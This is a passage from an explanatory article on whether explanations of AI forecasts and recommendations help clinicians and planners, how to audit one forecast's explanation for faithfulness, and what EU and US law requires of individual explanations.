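The AI's advice changed prescriptions significantly, but adding feature importance did not increase its influence. Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5 on average, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely.

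The AI system was trained by reinforcement learning to recommend treatments, not to forecast a sequence such as daily bed counts. The experiment also cannot show whether the doctors' decisions improved, because there is no agreed correct dose for these patients. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the advice alone may already have influenced the doctors as much as it could, which would leave little room for an explanation to add more.

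A different kind of explanation gave a more favourable result. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared point and interval counterfactuals. The ward's earlier counterfactual, 28 patients on Wednesday for a forecast of 34, is a point counterfactual. An interval version would be "With 28 or fewer patients on Wednesday, the forecast would have been 34 or lower". The experiment used a model that predicted house prices from ten features of each house, with no time series. The 236 participants received interval counterfactuals, point counterfactuals, feature importance scores or no explanation.

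When participants could see the AI's prediction, those given interval counterfactuals estimated true house prices more accurately than the control group. The other two explanation groups did not differ significantly from the control group. Röber and colleagues call this measure "model understanding", but it measures how well people used a prediction they could see. When participants had to guess what the AI would predict for new houses, no group did significantly better than another.

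The interval group also let the AI decide more often than the control group did, except when the researchers hid three of the ten features. People generally made larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI, so relying on it more probably helped them. It would help even if they could not tell the AI's good predictions from its bad ones, as in the example with 100 forecasts. The differences between explanation types were not significant, so the claim that intervals are clearly superior to other explanations is also too strong.

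### When the model is wrong

Researchers can test whether people reject bad advice by making some of the advice wrong on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes such an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

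| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This was an image task with a simulated system, so the exact figures do not apply to forecasts. The problem is still relevant to wards, because even very experienced readers rejected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. Staff could come to trust a forecaster in the same way after it has been right for ten days.

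There is little sign that explanations expose bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, in which explanations did not protect users from intentionally poor recommendations. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), doctors looked significantly more at unsafe AI recommendations than at safe ones, but they paid no more attention to any of four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe. They apparently noticed the unusual recommendations but did not turn to the explanations to investigate them. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not match how much they looked at them. This study, too, concerned recommendations rather than time-series forecasts.

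DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople looked at skin images. The study's results indicate that adding explanations might do more harm than good in some situations.

Incorrect explanations can also harm later decisions. Truss and colleagues describe research in which such explanations led people to infer flawed reasoning strategies, even when the AI's advice was correct, and people kept using these strategies after they stopped working with the AI. A manager who is wrongly told that Monday's count raised a forecast, and then sees the forecast come true, might keep using Monday's count in their own estimates.

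### Planners who adjust forecasts

In many companies, software produces a first forecast and a demand planner then adjusts it. This resembles the ward manager's job more than choosing between the AI's answer and one's own does, because planners can use part of a forecast and may have information that the software lacks.

Planners' adjustments to forecasts do not always help. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which manual changes introduced bias, overreaction and undocumented interventions. But *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) describes a study in which adjustments improved forecasts for promotions, particularly when the statistical model did not account for the promotions. It also describes a 2022 study in which planners made better adjustments with an interface that listed the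 variables behind the forecast. Such a list could help planners avoid adding a promotion's effect when the forecast already includes it.

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) tested interfaces with different degrees of transparency, using forecasts from Prophet, a statistical time-series model rather than a deep network. Participants' adjustments greatly improved the forecast for one product. The original forecast for that product was visibly too low and less accurate than simple exponential smoothing. People can evidently correct an error they see on a chart, and may not need an explanation to do so. Many participants who used the transparent interfaces saw value in the tool but wanted more time, experience or explanation to get used to it.

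Forecast value added measures whether adjustments help by comparing the error before and after adjustment for the same series and days. Suppose the forecast is 38 patients, the manager lowers it to 34 because four patients are going home, and the actual count is 33. The adjustment reduces the error from five patients to one, so the value added is four. On another day the forecast is 30, the manager raises it to 36 after a hectic morning, and the count is 31. This adjustment increases the error from one to five, which cancels the earlier gain.

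One well-informed adjustment and one overreaction cancel out in the average of zero. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a proposed design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, keeps the baseline, machine, adjusted and published forecasts instead of only the final number. It also recommends recording review time and cases in which users appropriately rejected an unsupported forecast. An experiment that randomly showed or withheld explanations could use these records to test whether explanations make adjustments more accurate.

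### Can staff tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one?

A manager probably can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. The faithful message about Thursday and the unfaithful one about Monday both fit the counts on the screen, and the one about Monday may fit the manager's experience better. Haas and colleagues found that many clinicians approved of SHAP explanations because they agreed with their experience. One said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Comparing an explanation with experience tests whether it is plausible, but an unfaithful explanation can also be plausible.

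The most direct evidence comes from a non-clinical experiment that Nagendran and colleagues cite. People changed their answers more when the advice came with an explanation, but poor explanations had as much influence as good ones.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants used a discriminatory model to judge whether eight candidates would pass the bar exam. The model's explanations contained different amounts of "trust junk", content that might persuade people the model was fair and useful. According to the title, this content led to unjustified support for the model. The task used personal profiles rather than time series.

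More encouragingly, clinicians can learn true facts about a forecaster from examples even when their overall trust in it stays the same. Eini Porat and colleagues showed three intensive-care clinicians different sets of examples from a heart-rate forecaster. The clinicians called the forecaster good and trustworthy whichever set they saw, including a randomly chosen one. But they noticed more about its behaviour with the better-chosen examples, and one correctly spotted that it gave more weight to the three most recent readings.

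In the second part of the *XForecast* study, people saw the actual forecast and judged how useful each text was. Their judgements agreed moderately with the automatic metrics (kappa 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). However, a text can be useful without being faithful. For example, "The forecast rises to 38" would be very useful to someone drawing the forecast, but it doesn't explain the forecast.

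None of these experiments compares faithful and unfaithful explanations of the same forecasts from a deep sequence model. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could randomly give managers a faithful or an unfaithful message, for both accurate and inaccurate forecasts. Managers would then rate the message, predict how changing a count would affect the forecast, and decide how many beds to staff. If they rated both messages similarly but made worse predictions with the unfaithful one, they would be failing to notice an error that affects them.

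Another group could use a what-if slider. If they changed Monday's count and the forecast stayed at 38, they would see within seconds that the explanation attributing the forecast to Monday's count was wrong. Staff may therefore be able to detect some unfaithful explanations by testing them on the forecaster, even if they cannot detect them by reading.

### Were the tasks and displays poorly chosen?

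Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that explanations significantly improved performance, though the effect seems to depend on the explanation, the task and the user's expertise. The circuit-board heatmaps they describe raised the share of defects inspectors found from 82% to 93% without slowing them down.

In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 people adjusted the settings of a virtual egg cooker to produce a soft-boiled egg. Explanations shown as a bar chart, a list of rules or written text all increased success and reduced the number of attempts by similar amounts. The underlying system searched for good settings and was not a sequence model.

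Defenders of explanations can therefore reply that the studies with disappointing results used the wrong tasks and displays. Nagendran and colleagues note that feature importance is a limited form of explanation, that their written cases lacked the dynamics of treating a real patient, and that doctors making repeated, demanding decisions may have quickly settled on a rule of thumb. Some doctors also found the highlighted variables physiologically implausible.

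The reply is reasonable because the successful explanations gave people something to check or act on. An inspector can look at the highlighted part of the circuit board and see whether a component is missing. The egg-cooker explanations showed which settings to change, and two of the three formats also gave suitable ranges. A feature-importance display shows a doctor which variables influenced the recommended dose, but not whether the dose is right.

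The same distinction applies to the ward. The manager can check "The model added 8, the rise since Tuesday" against what they know, but can't do that with "Wednesday: +12". For example, they may know that those eight patients came from a neighbouring ward that reopens tomorrow, which would be a good reason to reject the forecast of 38. The display that mentions the rise should therefore help managers reject bad forecasts when they know the cause of the rise, and help much less when they don't.

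Defenders of the reply need to make predictions of this kind before the experiment, because otherwise they could blame any negative result on the display. Experiments also need a fairer comparison than a forecast alone. The egg-cooker explanations included tuning advice that participants did not have in the tasks without explanations, so the advice alone might have worked just as well. An experiment on the ward could show the comparison group how accurate the forecaster had been after earlier jumps in occupancy, which might help the manager more than any attribution.

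Researchers also need to test explanations in daily work, where staff are busy and use the same forecaster for months. They rarely test even the models this way. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict outcomes for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Sixty-four reported some form of explainability, but only three evaluated their models prospectively.

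## Auditing one forecast: records, checks and the decision to show an explanation

Staff usually can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, so someone has to test it on the forecaster. An audit of one forecast uses checks from the earlier sections, starting with those that take the least effort, because an early failure can make the later checks pointless.

### Keeping the record

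The audit depends on what the software saved when it made the forecast. The record should contain:

- the version of the forecaster, for example a checksum of its weights
- the window exactly as the forecaster read it, with the preprocessing steps and any means and spreads they used
- the random seeds of the forecaster and the explanation method
- the target of the explanation, such as one future step or the 90th percentile
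- the explanation method, its settings and the fill value
- the chart or text that staff saw and, if a language model wrote it, the prompt and the model's version

The exact window matters because hospital databases change. If a clerk later corrects Tuesday's count from 22 to 23, an auditor who loads the week from the database will get a forecast of 37 and may blame the model for the difference from the original forecast.

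An explanation's settings can change which inputs it lists. Bento and colleagues tried five tolerances for grouping old events in TimeSHAP. The median sequence had 33 separately scored entries with the strictest tolerance and nine with the loosest. Two auditors who chose different tolerances could therefore list different events for the same fraud alert without either making a mistake.

The record should store the fill value as a number as well as a rule. The ward's fill value, 24, is the mean of its three counts. If the software stores only "window mean", it will compute a new mean whenever the auditor changes a count. Replacing Monday's 20 with 24 would then raise the fill value to 25.3, which would change Wednesday's contribution from 12 to 9.3 and Tuesday's from 2 to 3.3. Monday's count would seem to matter, even though changing it leaves the forecast at 38. The audit therefore keeps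 the fill value at 24.

### The checks in order

The auditor first reruns the stored version of the forecaster on the stored window. If the result differs from the original forecast by more than rounding error, the audit stops, because any further test would examine a different computation from the one that produced the original forecast.

Next, the auditor runs the model on the all-filled window and checks whether the contributions add up to the difference between that forecast and the original one. A mismatch often has a simple cause, such as a missing bar or a chart in log-odds labelled as probability. The check suits Shapley values and integrated gradients, but not occlusion, TIMING or masks, whose scores need not add up to this difference. KernelSHAP and the optional rescaling of Zhao and Ma's surrogate both force the total to match, so passing the check is then no evidence that the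 separate contributions are accurate. The auditor should ask for a surrogate's contributions before rescaling.

Checking the sum can also reveal effects that an analyst would miss in a short list of events. For the fraud alert with a score of 0.84, Bento and colleagues report contributions of 0.48, 0.24, 0.089, 0.049 and 0.001 for the five newest events. These add up to 0.859, more than the score itself. The starting score cannot be negative, so the older events together must have lowered the score by at least about 0.02.

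The auditor then replaces the credited inputs with fill values, restores them, and replaces the uncredited ones. The forecast should change a lot in the first run and very little in the second. The auditor needs to test the uncredited inputs together as well as one at a time, because two inputs that duplicate each other can each look unused when tested alone. Random sets of inputs of the same size can be removed for comparison. The auditor should also repeat all these runs with realistic replacements, such as values from the same days of another week, because an unusual fill value can distort the results.

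If the method uses random sampling, the auditor repeats it with new seeds. Even after pruning, TimeSHAP's values had a standard deviation about as large as their mean. With that much spread, a single run could easily give a value near 0 or 0.20 for a contribution of 0.10. Averaging ten independent runs would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.03, and reducing it to 0.01 would take nearly 100 runs.

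A second explanation method can reveal errors in the first, but it has to use the same target and fill value. Otherwise their results may differ only because the targets or fill values differ.

Finally, the auditor checks the text of the explanation. Each sentence about what would have changed the forecast needs its own model run on the altered window. The auditor compares the other sentences with the stored numbers, including their signs and order, and marks any claim that no number or run supports.

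### The audit of the ward's forecast

Suppose the manager saw a chart of Shapley values, computed with a fill value of 24, that showed +12 for Wednesday, +2 for Tuesday and 0 for Monday. The text beside it was "Occupancy has been climbing since Monday, which is why the forecast for Thursday is 38."

| Check | Window | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the forecast | 20, 22, 30 | 38 | Matches the record |
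| Check the sum | 24, 24, 24 | 24 | 12 + 2 = 38 − 24 |
| Remove Tuesday and Wednesday | 20, 24, 24 | 24 | Falls by the full 14 |
| Remove Monday | 24, 22, 30 | 38 | No change |
| Try a very low Monday | 5, 22, 30 | 38 | No change |
| Try a very high Monday | 40, 22, 30 | 38 | No change |
| Second method: occlude Wednesday | 20, 22, 24 | 26 | Contribution of +12, as in the chart |
| Second method: occlude Tuesday | 20, 24, 30 | 36 | Contribution of +2, as in the chart |
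| Add one patient on Tuesday | 20, 23, 30 | 37 | Falls by one |

The chart passes. A new random seed would not change the Shapley values, because with three inputs the software can compute them exactly from all eight subsets.

The text fails. A developer could defend "climbing since Monday" as a description of the ward, but "which is why" turns it into a claim about the forecast, and the forecast is the same whether the count rose or fell after Monday. The last row also confirms that the chart's +2 for Tuesday needs a caution beside it. A corrected message could read:

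> The forecast for Thursday is 38 patients (40 beds). If the count had been 24 on all three days, the forecast would have been 24. Compared with that, Wednesday's count of 30 adds 12, and Tuesday's count of 22 adds 2 because it is below 24. A higher count on Tuesday would have lowered the forecast. Monday's count has no effect.

The ward's formula proves the last sentence for every possible count. For a neural network, the three runs would show only that changing Monday's count to 5, 24 or 40 made no difference this week.

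### Who can run each check

| Person | Access they need | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Ward manager | A screen with a what-if slider | Counterfactuals, and whether the text matches the chart |
| Hospital analyst | The saved record, and permission to send altered windows to the forecaster | All the checks above, with occlusion or Shapley values |
| Developer | The weights, code and training data | The same, plus gradients and activation patching |
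| Outside auditor | The analyst's access, and evidence that the tested model is the one in use | The same as the analyst |

Most of the audit therefore needs no access to the network's internals. Bento and colleagues designed TimeSHAP for people in the analyst's position, who sometimes can reach a model only through a service that returns scores. But at their limit of 32,000 sampled subsets per explanation, ten repeats take up to 320,000 model runs, which a supplier may charge for or refuse.

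### When to show, qualify or withhold an explanation

Software can show an explanation without reservations if the forecast can be reproduced, the contributions add up where they should, and changing the credited inputs moves the forecast clearly more than changing random sets of the same size. Changing the uncredited inputs should barely move it, the main contributions should persist across new seeds, and every sentence should have passed its check. The organisation should set numerical thresholds for "clearly" and "barely" before the audit, in units that matter for the decision. On the ward, a change of less than one patient might count as "barely", because staffing is planned in whole beds.

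Some weaknesses call for a qualification:

- If the contributions depend heavily on the fill value, the display should state the comparison, as the corrected message does.
- If new seeds reorder only the small contributions, the software can merge them into one bar.
- If two inputs can replace each other, the text should name both.
- If the explanation comes from a surrogate, staff should see how far its forecast is from the forecaster's.

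The software should withhold the explanation if removing the uncredited inputs changes the forecast as much as removing the credited ones, or if a main contribution changes sign from one seed to the next. It must also remove any false sentence, though it may still show the chart. When it withholds the explanation, it can still show staff the forecast, its past accuracy and a note that no reliable explanation is available. If the forecast itself cannot be reproduced, staff also need a warning about the forecast.

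Zhao and Ma propose a different filter, their predictability score, which they use to measure confidence in both the forecast and its explanation. This makes sense for their surrogate because it imitates the ensemble less well on unpredictable series. If the explanation is computed on the forecaster itself, a low score is mainly a reason to doubt the forecast.

A full audit of every forecast may be too slow. Software can check the sum and the sentences each time, since this takes only a few runs. The removal tests and repeats can be kept for a random sample and for forecasts that staff dispute. The organisation should also count the explanations it withholds. If most of them are for unusual days, staff are losing explanations when forecasts need the most scrutiny.

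### How explanations exposed a fault in a fraud model

Checks on single explanations can also point to faults in the model. Bento and colleagues examined two fraud alerts, with scores of 0.57 and 0.84. Both clients were old, and age was among the most important channels in both alerts. They also averaged the attributions over every sequence the model had flagged. Age contributed 0.090 to the score on average, almost as much as the type of event, at 0.092, and at least as much as any channel for internet address or location.

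Age may be a legitimate predictor, because criminals often target older people. The attribution alone could not show whether the model had learned this real difference in risk or overestimated the risk for older clients. A later bias audit found that the model had higher false positive rates for older clients, meaning that it flagged their legitimate activity more often. The researchers do not report the size of the gap.

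That audit needed data on which alerts were wrong, broken down by age group. The model's overall false positive rate on the test data was only 0.89%, but rates can differ widely between groups even when the overall rate is low. For example, if a tenth of legitimate cases came from older clients, a rate of 3% for them and about 0.66% for everyone else would give the same overall rate.

The explanations were useful because they showed the researchers which groups to compare. But a low attribution for age would not have shown that the model ignored age, because it might have identified older clients from other inputs, such as account type or how often they log in.

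### What an audit can miss

The audit tests only the explanation, and a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong forecast. The organisation should add the actual count to the record when it arrives. After some months, it can check whether forecasts whose explanations passed differed in accuracy from those whose explanations failed.

The audit can also mislead if the auditor relies on explanations from the model's owner. The owner can change an explanation without falsifying any numbers by choosing a different fill value. Suppose a bank explains the fraud score of a 75-year-old client. If the fill value is the average client's age, say 45, age may get a large contribution. If the bank instead uses 75, the average in its group of older clients, age gets exactly zero, and the contributions still add up correctly. An auditor should therefore choose the fill value independently, or at least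 ask for results with several fill values.

A dishonest owner could also make the software treat altered windows differently from real ones. Fill values make altered windows easy to recognise, since no real client has made 2.7 logins. The software could use age when it scores real clients and switch to a harmless rule when it detects fill values. Most of the removal tests would then measure the harmless rule. Auditors can make this harder by testing with real records, for example pairs of clients with similar histories and very different ages. They should also compare the results with scores the live system gave before anyone announced an audit.

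### What the law requires for individual outputs in Europe

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. According to the *Article 86* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the right covers decisions that are based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The person must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

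This wording concerns the decision, so a bank would have to explain how staff used a score as well as what the score was. It does not mention attributions or faithfulness. The right does not cover most of the forecasters in the earlier examples. A bed forecast is not a decision about a person. Annex III's critical infrastructure category, which can include electricity supply, is exempt from Article 86, and the annex's credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Credit scoring and some insurance decisions are more likely to qualify.

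The right's practical effect today is less clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

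This reading is open to dispute because the postponed rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 depends on that classification. In addition, the amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A bank with an existing credit model could therefore argue that Article 86 does not bind it yet. Organisations would be unwise to rely on either reading until a court or regulator settles the point.

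The classification rules also affect systems that only advise staff. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, describes draft Commission guidelines under which a system can be high-risk even when humans are involved. Providers can still claim an exemption for some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work. The Commission expects to finish the guidelines by the end of 2026.

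European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice gave the opinion that this includes the reasons for a particular result. In February 2025, in a case about a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It added that a complex formula is not enough, but that telling people how far different data would have changed the result may be sufficient. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual, which an auditor can check by running the model on the changed data.

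### Credit and clinical software in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, an applicant turned down by an American lender is entitled to the specific principal reasons, whether or not the lender uses AI. Saying that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score is not enough. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, which amounts to a legal demand for faithfulness. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

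The commentary also allows lenders to use more than one comparison to choose the reasons. A lender can list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Like the choice of a fill value, the choice of comparison can change the reasons given for the same refusal. The first comparison comes closer to explaining the refusal, because it shows where the applicant fell short of people who narrowly got credit.

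An explanation can affect whether clinical software counts as a medical device. A 2016 federal law exempts decision-support software from device regulation if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration recommended that developers describe the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, so developers should use the newer version.

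A chart of contributions alone is weak support for such a review. Many sequence models would not qualify for the exemption even with a better explanation, because the law excludes software that analyses a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system. A model that forecasts from continuous heart-monitor data would probably be excluded.
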